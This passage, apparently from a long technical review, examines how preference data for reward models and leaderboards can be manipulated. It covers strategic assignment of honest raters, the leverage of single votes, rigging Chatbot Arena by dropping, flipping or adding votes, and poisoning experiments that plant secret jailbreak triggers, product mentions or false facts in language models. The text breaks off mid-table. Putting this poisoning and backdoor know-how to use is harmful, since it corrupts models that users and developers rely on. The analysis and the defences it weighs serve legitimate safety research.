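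In a second test, malicious raters scored every item, all using the same set of random scores, while honest raters each scored only about 8% of the items. If 10% of raters are malicious, they supply about 58% of the scores. Mehestan with L = 0.1 was much more resistant to them than a version with no cap, and the cap had reduced accuracy only slightly when everyone was honest. But random scores are a crude attack, and an attack concentrated on one item would be a harder test.

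The main drawback of the cap is that items with few raters score near zero. Because the last step uses L/7, an item with three raters can score at most 3L/7. With L = 0.1 that is 0.043, although each rater's scores initially run from 0 to 1. Two items can both score 0.043 even if all three raters liked one far more than the other. An item needs 70 raters to reach a score of 1. The experiments don't measure this drawback, because correlation doesn't change when all items' scores shrink equally.

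Most preference datasets have far fewer than 70 raters per item, so a cap this strict would erase much of what raters reported. A developer could reduce the loss by replacing zero with a better default, such as a score predicted from other data. The scores of rarely judged items would then stay near that prediction, and an outsider might try to manipulate the prediction instead of the raters.

### Small panels of honest raters

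A small panel can give a misleading answer even if every rater is honest. If 55% of a large pool would call a prompt harmful, most of a random panel of five will disagree 41% of the time. If 70% of the pool would call it harmful, this still happens 16% of the time.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) examined how the choice of raters affects such panels. It used data from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire et al., 2026), in which the same 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. The prompts deliberately include many borderline cases. The first paper split the raters into a more consistent and a less consistent half, based on how much each person's ratings varied within a topic compared with random sets of that person's ratings. It then repeatedly drew five raters and called a prompt harmful if most of them rated it above 50.

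Panels of consistent raters gave a different majority label from panels drawn from everyone on 17 prompts, about 11%. Panels of inconsistent raters did so on 11 prompts, about 7%. The paper's headline figure of 18.6% seems to be the sum of the two, so it overstates the effect of removing inconsistent raters. The consistent half also rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average.

It is less clear that the consistent raters were better. Prompts on the same topic can differ greatly in how harmful they are, so a rater who distinguishes carefully between mild and severe requests may count as inconsistent. A developer who filters raters by this measure might make the safety labels stricter while believing they are only removing noise.

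Balancing panels by demographic group would not remove much of this variation. Li and colleagues found that raters' demographic and psychological traits explained only about 2% of the variance in ratings when taken separately, and 7% when the model included combinations of traits.

### Choosing which honest rater judges which item

Whoever assigns the items can exploit disagreements among raters without bribing anyone. If 998 of 1,000 raters consider a response safe and two consider it unsafe, an assigner who can identify those two can put both on a panel of three and get a majority for "unsafe" with every rater voting honestly.

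Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026), in *Feedback Gerrymandering*, tested how far this can change a trained model. The assigner cannot change how many items each person judges, how many people judge each item, or, where quotas apply, the demographic makeup of each panel. The assigner also cannot see anyone's answers to the current items, so must predict them from past answers. Because workloads are fixed, the assigner cannot give more work to people who often answer "unsafe" and can gain only by exploiting disagreements that depend on the content. For example, if Alice is stricter than Bob about health and Bob is stricter about politics, giving Alice the health item and Bob the political one makes "unsafe" answers more likely on both.

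The main experiment used DICES, a dataset in which 104 people judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. Liu and colleagues split the conversations into 100 for history, 104 for training and 146 for testing. Three people judged each training conversation, and each person judged three. A statistical model predicted each person's answers from the general pattern and from how that person had differed from it on similar conversations. An optimizer then assigned people to conversations to get the most predicted "unsafe" answers. The researchers used the selected people's real answers to train a small language model, Qwen3.5-2B, to flag unsafe conversations.

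In one split of the data, the trained model flagged 72.37% of the test conversations, compared with 15.64% when assignments ignored past answers. In a second split, the figures were 5.02% and 0%. The training data changed much less. In the first split, the share of "unsafe" answers rose from about 35% to 44%. The flag rate probably rose so much more because many of the model's scores were close to the cutoff for flagging.

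The baseline is also unstable. The 15.64% is the average of two neutral assignments, one with no flags and the other with a flag rate of about 31%. Liu and colleagues therefore added six more neutral assignments for comparison, and also tested a larger DICES dataset with 144 people.

| Design | Change in flag rate, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 104 people, first split | +63.1 | 48.5 to 76.7 |
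| 104 people, second split | +5.0 | 0.05 to 12.7 |
| 144 people, 3 judgments each | +8.9 | 5.0 to 13.1 |
| 144 people, 9 judgments each | +6.1 | −2.6 to 14.1 |

The first and third results are solid. The second interval barely excludes zero, and it includes zero when calculated another way. The fourth result changes sign, to −5.5, when the comparison uses the original two neutral assignments. Assigning raters strategically can therefore have a very large effect, but an assigner could not count on one. These models were trained on only 104 to 432 conversations, and a model with more training data might be less sensitive.

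Control experiments confirmed that the assigner needs information about how particular people judge particular content. When Liu and colleagues gave the predictor each person's history under someone else's name, the flag rate in the first split fell to about 1%. When they kept the pooled data the same but linked only ten past answers to each person instead of 100, the increase over the two neutral assignments shrank from 57 points to 8.

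Checking answers for honesty would not detect this kind of manipulation. Liu and colleagues calculated that someone would have to falsify 94 or 95 of the 312 answers, depending on the neutral assignment, to turn a neutral dataset from the first split into the steered one. Reassigning the same number of judgments among honest raters produces identical training data.

Their theoretical results show that whoever assigns comparisons to raters can reverse the majority preferences of a whole pool. In their example, 27 raters rank three responses, and a majority of 15 to 12 supports the same order on every pair. Each rater answers one comparison, and each comparison gets nine answers. Depending on who answers which comparison, the honest answers can produce any pattern of majorities, including the opposite order or a cycle.

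### Fixing some assignments in advance

Liu and colleagues tested remedies mainly on a second dataset, in which 48 people rated how hazardous the traffic looked in short road videos. Three people rated each of 288 training videos. An assigner who wanted higher ratings raised the trained model's average score by 3.6 points out of 100, and one who wanted lower ratings reduced it by 3.5, leaving a gap of 7.0 points. Doubling the number of raters per video reduced the gap only to about 6.3. The gap disappeared when the experimenters kept each person's history but shuffled which videos it referred to.

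The most effective restriction was to fix half of the assignments by a rule that ignores past answers and let the assigner choose the rest. This reduced the gap from 7.04 to 2.76 points with one type of image model and from 9.00 to 3.47 with another. Both gaps fell by about 61%, although only half of the assignments were fixed. The fixed assignments also take up places on panels and in people's workloads, which limits how the assigner can make the remaining assignments. Each person still judged the same number of videos, so the restriction required no extra ratings.

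Another restriction grouped similar videos and fixed how many each person judged from each group. This reduced the gap to 5.0 points, compared with about 6.9 when the groups ignored content. The same approach did not help on the chatbot conversations, where estimated manipulation was slightly higher, though the intervals included zero. Its success depends on whether the groups match the topics people disagree about.

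A developer can also correct the model afterwards with a separate set of ratings that the assigner did not influence. Adjusting each model's average score to match such a set removed most of the shift in average ratings, but the upward assignment still increased the share of videos flagged as highly hazardous by 5.6 percentage points. Also adjusting the spread of the scores left no clear effect in either direction.

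Liu and colleagues did not train models on the chatbot data with half of the assignments fixed, but they calculated how much an assigner who knew every answer in advance could change the share of "unsafe" training answers. With no fixed assignments, the assigner could set that share almost anywhere from 0% to 100%. Fixing half of the assignments limited the range to about 50 percentage points. Fixing all of them would leave the assigner no influence, but the developer could then no longer match raters to items by expertise or availability.

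## How a few comparisons change a fitted preference model

When a developer fits scores to raters' choices, one comparison may barely move a score while another moves it a hundred times as far, even if the developer controls who judges what. How far a comparison moves the scores is called its leverage, and it depends on how surprising the rater's answer is and how much other data connects the two responses being compared.

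### One more vote on a single pair

Suppose n raters have compared A with B, and a share p of them preferred A. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the best fit predicts exactly as many wins for A as there were, so the predicted chance that A beats B is p. Then one more rater votes. Let y be 1 if the vote is for A and 0 if it is for B. The old fit expected p wins from this vote and got y, so the scores must move until they predict y − p more wins. Widening the gap between the scores by a small amount Δ raises the predicted chance by about p(1 − p)Δ, and the predicted number of wins by about n p(1 − p)Δ. Setting the two equal gives

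change in gap ≈ (y − p) / (n p(1 − p))

If 100 raters are evenly split between A and B, one more vote moves the gap between the two scores by 0.02 in either direction. If 90 of the 100 prefer A, one more vote for A widens the gap by only about 0.01, but one more vote for B narrows it by about 0.10. The predicted chance that a rater prefers A changes by less than one percentage point in each case. The gap can change more because, near certainty, a small change in the chance corresponds to a large change in the scores, and training uses the scores.

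### Responses that raters rarely compare

Suppose raters have compared A with B 100 times, C with D 100 times, and B with C only ten times, with every pair evenly split, so all four scores are equal. One more vote for A over B widens the gap between their scores by 0.02. One more vote for B over C widens the gap between theirs by about 0.2. That vote also raises A along with B, because A is linked to C and D only through B, so both A and B now rank above C and D.

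We can calculate leverage in a larger set of comparisons by treating each compared pair as a wire with resistance 1/(n p(1 − p)), so pairs with many comparisons have low resistance. A new vote on a pair moves its gap by about (y − p) × R, where R is the effective resistance of the whole network between the two responses. In the example, R is 0.4 between B and C and 0.04 between A and B.

A second route between B and C reduces leverage. If raters also compare A with D ten times and split evenly, R between B and C falls to about 0.22, and a vote for B over C moves their gap by about 0.11. The same vote now raises A by about 0.09 relative to D, and B by about 0.01 relative to A, even though the rater compared neither pair. A vote between two responses can therefore change the rank of a third. *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (2026) notes that adding a comparison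 never increases the effective resistance between any two items, so a developer can reduce leverage by collecting more comparisons between poorly connected groups.

Resistance also determines how accurate the scores are when all raters are honest. Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama (2019), in *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, showed that with many comparisons per pair, the error in estimated quality grows with the square root of the resistance. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, proved a related bound for the standard fit on a wide range of comparison networks, which also depends on how well connected the whole network is. Leverage, however, is proportional to the resistance itself. In the first example, the link between B and C has ten times the resistance of the link between A and B, so its random error is only about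 three times as large, but a deliberately chosen vote there has ten times the effect.

### Labels that change the scores of unrated text

When a reward model's score is a weighted sum of features, one more comparison changes the score of any text z, whether or not a rater has seen it, by about

f(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ d (y − p)

Here f(z) lists the features of z, and d is the difference in features between the two responses the rater compared. H is the sum of p(1 − p) d dᵀ over all earlier comparisons, so it is large for features with plenty of data. A label has the most leverage when it concerns a feature that rarely differs between compared responses.

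Suppose a dataset has 1,000 comparisons. In 990 of them, the responses differ only in length, by one unit, and in the other ten they differ only in whether they mention a certain product. Raters' votes are split evenly within each group. One more vote for a longer response raises the weight on length by about 0.002, while one more vote for a response that mentions the product raises the weight on mentions by about 0.2. If an outsider adds five votes for responses that mention the product, the tally becomes ten to five and the weight rises to ln 2, or 0.69. The reward model then predicts that 67% of raters would prefer an answer with the product to an otherwise identical one without it, on every prompt.

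Real reward models are harder to analyze because training usually changes the features as well as the weights. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) warns that a reward model can also amplify signals in the underlying language model's features that are unrelated to raters' preferences. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) adapts the calculation to neural reward models by estimating how each training label affects the model's errors on a small set of trusted comparisons. For example, a trusted set that favors concise answers can expose labels that reward length. The method can miss problems that the trusted set doesn't cover, and a developer who has never thought about product mentions is unlikely to include any.

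Random mistakes do much less damage than deliberately chosen labels. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that experimenters swapped about 16% of labels at random before the average score gap between preferred and rejected responses halved in one reward model, and about 33% in a larger one.

### Searching for the worst votes to drop

A developer or auditor can use leverage to check how much a ranking depends on a few votes. Broderick, Giordano and Meager introduced the approach for economics in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (2020). They found that removing less than 1% of the sample could reverse some results from prominent studies. In one trial of small loans, removing 15 of more than 16,500 households was enough to reverse a result.

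Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, applied it to leaderboards of AI models. Their main example is Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A Bradley–Terry fit to the votes then ranks the models. Trying every small set of votes would take too long, since 57,477 votes contain about 1.65 billion sets of just two. The method takes a shortcut:

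1. Fit the scores to all the votes.
2. Take a model inside the top k and one outside it, starting with the closest scores.
3. Use the first-order formula to estimate how dropping each vote would change the gap between them.
4. Drop the votes with the largest estimated effects in the desired direction, up to a set limit.
5. Fit the scores again without those votes and check whether the two models have changed places.

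If they have not, the search moves on to the next pair. The check takes less than three minutes on a laptop for about 50,000 votes. The table shows how many dropped votes were enough to change the leader.

| Dataset | Judges | Votes dropped | Total votes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI | 9 | 49,938 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | People | 28 | 29,845 | 0.09% |
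| WebDev Arena (building web pages) | People | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena (answers using web search) | People | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench (80 prepared questions) | AI | 40 | 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-bench | People | 92 | 3,355 | 2.74% |

The two Chatbot Arena votes decided which of two preview versions of GPT-4 came first. In both, one of these versions had lost to a much weaker model. Huang and colleagues showed the answers to GPT-5.1, which preferred the GPT-4 answer each time. Such upsets have high leverage because y − p is close to its maximum size. Removing votes at random has much less effect. When the researchers randomly removed 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes (about 575), the leader stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials. On every other dataset, it stayed the same in all 100.

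Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is sturdier because it uses expert judges and carefully designed questions. But MT-bench also compares only six models, so it averages more than 200 human votes per pair, while the Chatbot Arena data covers 64 models and averages fewer than 30. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. It also doesn't show that either human or AI judges generally produce more fragile rankings. On Chatbot Arena, the human votes were slightly more fragile at four of the five values of k tested, but on MT-bench the AI votes were more fragile at all three.

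The method's last step is an exact refit, so any ranking it reports as fragile is fragile. But it can miss other fragile rankings, because it estimates the effect of dropping a group of votes by adding up the effects of dropping each one alone. Suppose nine of the ten votes on a pair are false votes for B, and the tenth is an honest vote for C. The fitted gap is ln 9, or 2.2. The estimated effect of dropping one false vote is to narrow the gap by 0.11, so dropping eight should narrow it by about 0.9. But dropping eight leaves one vote on each side and a gap of zero. Statisticians call this masking. Each false vote looks unimportant because the remaining false votes keep the gap wide when it is dropped. In tests on linear regression, Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, found that several fast approximations missed fragile results. A slower method,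 which removes one point, refits and repeats, passed every test.

### Dropping, flipping and adding votes

The 0.003% figure comes from a dropping test, which checks whether a conclusion depends on a few votes already in the data. It doesn't measure how many votes someone would need to rig the leaderboard, and a conclusion can be this fragile even if every rater is honest. A flipping test reverses existing votes, as could happen if an intruder edited labels or if someone captured raters who would otherwise have voted honestly. An adding test inserts new votes and leaves the existing ones unchanged, as fake accounts do.

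The three actions also differ in strength. Dropping a vote moves the gap on its pair by about |y − p| × R, and flipping it moves the gap by about R. On an evenly split pair, one flip moves the gap as much as two drops. Flipping an upset does little more than dropping it, because dropping it already moves the gap by nearly R.

In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) compared the three on the same datasets. The table gives the number of votes their search needed to change the leader, with a limit of 5% of the data.

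| Dataset | Drop | Flip | Add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human judges | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judges | 9 | 6 | 21 |
| WebDev Arena | 179 | 12 | Not found |
| MT-bench, human judges | 92 | 46 | Not found |

These numbers are sufficient, but a smaller set might also work. Huang and colleagues needed to drop only 2 comparisons on Chatbot Arena and 18 on WebDev Arena, possibly because the two teams treated ties differently. Adding votes did not change the MT-bench result, probably because the search was limited rather than because the result is robust. Under the formula, adding a vote for the runner-up over the leader changes their gap more than deleting one of the leader's wins over the runner-up.

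Oyarhoseini and colleagues also tried a stricter test, in which the lower-ranked model had to end up ahead by more than the statistical uncertainty in the scores. This took about 13 times as many changes on average, though many rankings still failed within the 5% limit.

### Rigging public leaderboards

Someone who wants to rig a leaderboard usually can't delete other people's votes, and the site chooses which models to show. Two 2025 studies simulated rigging under these limits, using about 1.7 million past Chatbot Arena votes. Both assumed that a dishonest voter could often work out which models had written the answers, and neither changed the real leaderboard.

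*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), a study done with the site's developers, considered a voter who votes only when a chosen model appears. Moving the fifth-ranked model to first took about 3,100 votes, and moving the last of 129 models up four places took 381. Models with few votes were easier to move, as expected from the n in the formula. The voter also had to look at about 206,000 pairs that didn't include the chosen model in the first case, and about 24,000 in the second.

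*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) tested a voter who rigs votes on every pair. After 20,000 pairs, the chosen model rose about ten places on average, compared with four when the voter rigged only pairs that included it. The model still rose five or six places when it never appeared in a rigged vote, because votes on its competitors changed its score relative to theirs. In a smaller simulation with more realistic limits on what the voter knew, the average gain was three to five places.

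Both studies tested defences:

- **Blocking repetitive voters.** In the simulations by Min and colleagues, suspending users who repeated the same choice many times removed about 80% of the gain from one simple strategy.
- **Detecting unusual voting patterns.** This worked against crude riggers, but those who imitated ordinary voters mostly escaped detection.
- **Discarding unlikely votes.** When the site ignored new votes against any model with more than a 70% predicted chance of winning, the best strategies still gained six or seven places. This filter also discards honest upsets, so it would exaggerate the favorites' lead.
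- **Publishing slightly altered scores.** In the study with the site's developers, this helped to expose voters who copied the public ranking, but more noise made the ranking less useful.

The developers' study also recommends logins, limits on votes per account and tests that screen out bots. It concludes that these measures raise the cost of rigging but cannot stop someone who hires many real people.

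Larger datasets take more added votes to manipulate, but only roughly in proportion to their size. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) found this in *Leaderboard Hacking*, using about 100,000 votes on 55 models. Adding up to 10,000 votes raised some models by as many as 20 places, and gains of two or three places often took fewer than 2,000. Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, has over five million votes on its text leaderboard, so 2% of that total would be about 100,000 votes.

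Fleisig and colleagues also raised models by up to 15 places by adding honest comparisons in languages where the chosen model did well. Checking votes for honesty would not detect this. They suggest grouping prompts by topic or language and giving each group equal weight, so that many similar prompts cannot dominate the ranking.

### When a small change in scores matters

If the top two models are almost equally good, it hardly matters to users which one comes first. For a model with about 1,800 votes, the average in the Chatbot Arena data, dropping two surprising losses raises the score by roughly 0.005, enough to turn an even match into one it wins 50.1% of the time. First place is fragile largely because the top two models are nearly tied. When Huang and colleagues removed the second-ranked model from the data, changing the leader took 38 dropped votes instead of 2. When they removed the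 second- to fifth-ranked models, it took 63, which is still only 0.1% of the votes.

The order of near-equal models can still matter to their developers, because a high rank brings publicity and customers. A leaderboard can reduce this problem by declaring ties, as LMArena does in one of its rankings, where models share a place if the uncertainty ranges of their scores overlap. But dropping 29 votes from the Chatbot Arena data changed which models shared first place.

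In training, the size of a score change matters more than the order of the scores. Under the usual penalty with τ = 0.1, a score increase of 0.005 multiplies a response's odds by only e^(0.005/0.1), or 1.05. But the five votes in the product example raise the score by ln 2, which multiplies the odds by 2^10, or 1,024. If the alternative is an otherwise identical answer without the product, an answer with it would go from appearing once in 10,000 responses to about 9% of the time. With 1,000 evenly split comparisons about the product instead of ten, the same five votes would multiply the odds by only about 1.1.

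Testing the reward model on held-out comparisons may not reveal the problem. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) cites evidence that a reward model can predict raters' choices accurately and still give poor results once a developer optimizes a policy against it. In the example, only 1% of comparisons involve the product, so getting all of them wrong would lower the reward model's accuracy on similar test data by at most one percentage point.

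## Poisoning experiments on preference data

Preference poisoning means altering or adding comparisons in the training data to change the trained model's behavior. Since 2023, several teams have tried it on models they trained themselves, with widely varying results. In one experiment, altering 0.3% of labels moved a response from the bottom of a reward model's ranking to the top. In another, random errors in 16% of labels only halved the gaps between scores. Much of the difference comes from what the attacker controlled and what the experimenters counted as success.

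### The first experiments

A rater who only chooses between two responses can falsify the label but not the text. *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) and *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) simulate an attacker with only this power. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023), the simulated rater also writes the prompts, as Anthropic's early raters did. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) and *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) let the attacker supply the text of responses as well, which is closer to tampering with a public dataset than to bribing a rater.

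The table gives their main results, with model sizes in billions of parameters (B).

| Study | Models | Share altered or added | Effect on the reward model | Effect on the final language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 7B | 5% | Scored the longer response higher in 50% of test pairs, up from 42% | 73% of answers were longer than the clean model's |
| Rando and Tramèr | 7B and 13B | 0.5% to 10% | At 0.5%, picked the safer response about 44% of the time instead of 75% when a secret trigger was in the prompt | Harmful answers to prompts with the trigger, from about 5% |
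| Wu and colleagues | 7B | 0.3% to 5% | At 0.3%, one chosen response outscored all others | At 1%, gave a chosen response 93% of the time, up from under 1% |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | 3B reward model, 11B language model | 1% or 4.6% | Preferred answers that mentioned a chosen name 80% to 95% of the time | Mentioned the name as intended in 18 of 24 cases |
| Fu and colleagues | 21 models, 0.5B to 14B | 3% | None, because DPO has no separate reward model | Mentions of a chosen name rose by 1 to 82 percentage points |

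Rando and Tramèr found the reward model much easier to corrupt than the language model trained with it. Altering 212 conversations (0.5%) was enough to make the reward model favor harmful responses more than half the time when the trigger appeared. The language model stayed safe until about 5% of the conversations (roughly 2,100) were altered. Altering 3% was enough if reinforcement learning ran twice as long or if the attack covered a single topic, though a single-topic attack seldom worked on other topics.

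A plausible cause of the gap between the two stages is that the language model writes its own responses during reinforcement learning, and the attacker can neither write nor label them. The corrupted reward model can reinforce a harmful answer only if the language model happens to produce one on a prompt that contains the trigger, and more poisoned prompts create more chances for this to happen.

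Wu and colleagues changed the language model by altering only 1% of the labels, but they targeted just one response to one prompt, a much narrower goal. Their dataset also contained many near-identical responses, so a few altered labels could affect everything that resembled the target. The 0.3% that corrupted the reward model was about 90 of 30,000 labels. The language-model results come from a single training run. In the team's other tests, an attack that altered 5% of labels always succeeded on product recommendations but only about half the time on Atari games. In two of three simulated robot tasks, it succeeded only slightly more than half the time even at 10%.

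*Best-of-Venom* describes an attack meant to make a model mention a target company or group favorably or unfavorably. In training, the model generated 32 answers to each prompt and learned from the one the reward model scored highest. Repeating this three times increased the attack's effect. In 10 of the 12 cases with a favorable goal, at least 95% of the selected answers mentioned the target favorably, even where it was irrelevant. Unfavorable mentions were harder to produce, and in five cases they stayed at or below 3%.

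Baumgärtner and colleagues had also poisoned the examples that the language model learned from before reinforcement learning. When they ranked the drafts with a clean reward model instead, that model picked few answers containing the name until most drafts contained it. Getting the example answers and the comparisons from different sources would therefore make this attack harder.

*PoisonBench* tested whether larger models resist poisoning better and found no consistent pattern. Larger models were more vulnerable in the Qwen-2.5 family and less vulnerable in the Yi-1.5 family. Fu and colleagues also varied the share of poisoned data and found that the logarithm of the chosen name's frequency rose roughly linearly with that share. On the line fitted for Qwen-1.5-14b and the name "Trump", the name appears in 0.3% of answers with no poison, 0.4% at a poisoned share of 0.1%, 1.8% at 1%, and 71%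 at 3%. These figures suggest that the danger rises steeply somewhere between 1% and 3%, although Fu and colleagues concluded that even a small amount of poison can change a model dramatically.

Ordinary tests detected almost none of the poisoning's effects. In Rando and Tramèr's experiment, the reward model's accuracy on normal prompts was about 74% with 10% of the data poisoned, and 73% with none. Most models in *PoisonBench* behaved almost exactly like clean ones when the trigger was absent.

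### Random errors and chosen ones

*Aligning to Illusions* randomly swapped labels in comparisons from Anthropic's early project. Swapping 16.3% of the labels halved the reward margin (the average score gap mentioned earlier) for DeBERTa, a model with 86 million parameters. Gemma-2-2B, which has two billion parameters, reached the same reduction at 32.6%.

A simple calculation gives a figure between the two. Suppose a share p of raters prefer A to B, and each label then flips with probability s. The recorded share differs from one half by

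(1 − 2s) × (p − ½)

If a share s of the labels is flipped at random, the score gap between two closely scored responses shrinks to about 1 − 2s of its original size, so flipping about 25% of the labels halves the gap. Random errors weaken every preference, but with enough data they reverse none as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong.

A targeted attack needs far fewer corrupted labels than random errors do, because it can concentrate them on a small part of the data. Suppose 1% of comparisons concern a certain topic, and raters prefer cautious answers on that topic by 70% to 30%. An attacker can reverse that majority by flipping just over a fifth of the topic's labels from cautious to incautious, which is about 0.2% of the whole dataset. Random errors in 0.2% of all labels would lower the 70% only to 69.9%. An attacker who uses a secret trigger has no majority to overcome, because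 no honest comparison contains the trigger.

The 16.3% and the 0.5% therefore measure different things, and their ratio does not show how much more efficient a deliberate attack is. *RLHFPoison* has a fairer comparison, with the same goal and the same 5% budget:

| Labels flipped | Answers longer than the clean model's | Average length, in tokens | Answers flagged as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 63 | 7.4% |
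| 5%, picked at random from suitable pairs | 57% | 74 | 13.7% |
| 5%, picked deliberately | 73% | 86 | 9.9% |

Choosing which pairs to flip deliberately, rather than at random, roughly doubled the extra length and did less harm to safety, which also makes the attack harder to notice. The random flips were drawn only from pairs in which raters had preferred the shorter response, so random flips across the whole dataset would probably have lengthened answers less.

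Which examples the attacker poisons doesn't always matter, though. In Rando and Tramèr's experiments, poisoning only the most harmful conversations corrupted the reward model about as much as poisoning random ones. The trigger itself probably caused most of the corruption.

*Aligning to Illusions* also tested errors concentrated in particular kinds of pairs. Swapping the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps reversed 40% of DeBERTa's preferences on test pairs. Swapping the 30% with the largest gaps reversed 23%, and swapping a random 30% reversed about 20%. Under the leverage formula, swapping the pairs with the largest gaps should have reversed more preferences than swapping those with the smallest, since a false vote on a clear pair is more surprising. The formula predicts poorly here, perhaps because it describes the effect of one extra vote, not of tens of thousands of altered labels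 on a neural network.

Developers may not notice even heavy random corruption. With 10% of labels swapped, DeBERTa's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. With 50% swapped, using the reward model to pick the best of 64 answers was no better than picking one at random. Even so, the reward model's scores for the selected answers kept rising as the number of candidates grew.

Raters may not notice altered labels either. In the same study, 50 people chose between pairs of responses and then explained some of their choices. In 200 cases, the page showed the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it, and they noticed the switch in only 9% of those cases. Asking raters to confirm their stored answers would therefore be a weak defense against an intruder who edits labels.

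### The smallest number of flips

In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) work out how few labels an attacker could flip and still get the same reward model, when the model's score is a weighted sum of fixed features. For each feature, the labels affect the Bradley–Terry fit only through the preferred response's value minus the rejected response's value, summed over all comparisons. Two sets of labels with the same sums therefore produce exactly the same reward model.

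Suppose there is one feature, and the two responses differ by ten units in one comparison and by one unit in each of ten others. Flipping the first label changes the total difference between chosen and rejected responses as much as flipping the other ten, so an attack that flips the ten uses nine more flips than it needs. With many features, the most efficient attack flips the smallest set of labels that produces the desired change in every feature's total.

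Kusaka and colleagues also derive a lower limit. Write an existing attack as a list d with one entry per comparison, which is 0 if the label stays the same and +1 or −1 if it flips. Let Pd be the part of that list that affects the totals (mathematically, its projection onto the space spanned by the features). Then

number of flips ≥ (sum of squared entries of Pd) / (largest entry of Pd, ignoring signs)

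In the example, the limit is exactly one flip. The derivation allows fractional flips, so an attacker who must flip whole labels may only be able to approximate the desired reward model.

If there are N comparisons and n features, the labels can vary in N independent ways but the totals in at most n. When N is much larger than n, many sets of label flips have the same effect, and the attacker can look for one that needs few flips. Adding features to the model never reduces the number of flips needed, as long as the original features remain. This guarantee applies only when the features stay fixed during training, and most real training changes them.

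The team then used the theory to reduce the number of label flips in the 5% attack from *RLHFPoison* on three models with up to 13 billion parameters, trained with DPO. The attack needed 8% to 13% fewer flips on a dataset of about 74,000 comparisons, and 20% to 30% fewer on one of 160,800. It needed just as many on a dataset of only 3,820 comparisons, which had fewer comparisons than the models had features once the team had set some aside for testing.

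On the largest dataset, flipping fewer labels also weakened the attack. For Phi-3.5-mini, the original attack lengthened answers by 55%, while the version with fewer flips lengthened them by only 27%. Even with the largest reduction, the attacker had to flip about 3.5% of the labels, or 5,600, so these experiments don't show that a handful of flips can control a large dataset. They also assume that the attacker can see every comparison and label, which an intruder might but a rater normally can't. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) adds that a binary label affects the final policy less directly and less predictably than a numerical reward does.

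An attacker may do better when the developer collects comparisons during training. In *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF*, Yang, Lyu and colleagues prove that an attacker who intercepts raters' answers and replaces some of them can steer such an algorithm very close to a chosen policy. They argue that the number of replacements stays small because the algorithm increasingly sticks to the behavior it rates highest, which leaves fewer answers to falsify. But this attacker controls the whole channel between raters and the developer, far more than a few captured raters control.

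### Votes from ordinary users

A dishonest chatbot user can manipulate preference data without being hired as a rater or breaking into a database. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated a user who could write prompts and vote answers up or down, but could not write the answers. They trained Zephyr-7B-beta and checked the results on Qwen2.5-7B, another model with about seven billion parameters. In the experiment on made-up facts, they poisoned 200 of the 2,000 training examples.

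The team reports that a few hundred such interactions could teach a model false facts about an imaginary animal, plant false financial news and make the code it wrote less secure. This worked with DPO and with KTO, a method that learns from single upvotes and downvotes instead of pairs. When the experimenters inserted the false examples directly, the model chose the false statement in 97% of multiple-choice questions and repeated it in 93% of open ones. Its score on a general knowledge test barely changed, from 63.2% to 62.9%. The 97% and 93% figures are an upper limit for the method, since an ordinary user can't insert examples.

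The poisoned share, 10%, is also far larger than one user could normally reach. In a training set with a million votes, 200 would be 0.02%. It is unclear how much this dilution would help. Hillel and colleagues cite work by Souly and colleagues (2025) suggesting that the number of poisoned examples matters, not their share. Rando and Tramèr concluded the opposite from their own experiment, in which training for longer on a 3% share was less effective than raising the share to 5%.

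Both could be right in different cases. A million honest votes on other subjects do little to contradict 200 votes about an imaginary animal, because nobody else has voted on it. An attack on a well-known company's reputation would compete with many honest votes about the same company. Reinforcement learning adds another obstacle for the attacker, because prompts that are rare in the training set get very little of the training.

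*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) treats training in which a program checks the answers as essentially immune to preference poisoning, because such training uses no outside preference labels. The paper mentions one exception, decentralized training, in which untrusted computers contribute the responses. However, a program can't check the answers to most of what people ask a chatbot.

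No model trained on poisoned data in these studies had more than 14 billion parameters, and none was a current commercial model. *PoisonBench* found mixed results on size, which give no reason to expect larger models to be safer but don't show that the same percentages apply to them.

### From comparisons to raters

The experiments measure poisoning as a share of the data, but an outsider has to gain control of individual raters to poison it. The table therefore converts these shares into numbers of raters, for a pool of 1,000 raters who make 100,000 comparisons. In the equal case, each rater makes 100 comparisons. In the concentrated case, the ten busiest raters make 2,000 each, as in the earlier example.

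| Share altered | What it did | Raters needed, equal workloads | Concentrated, busiest raters first | Concentrated, none of the ten busiest |
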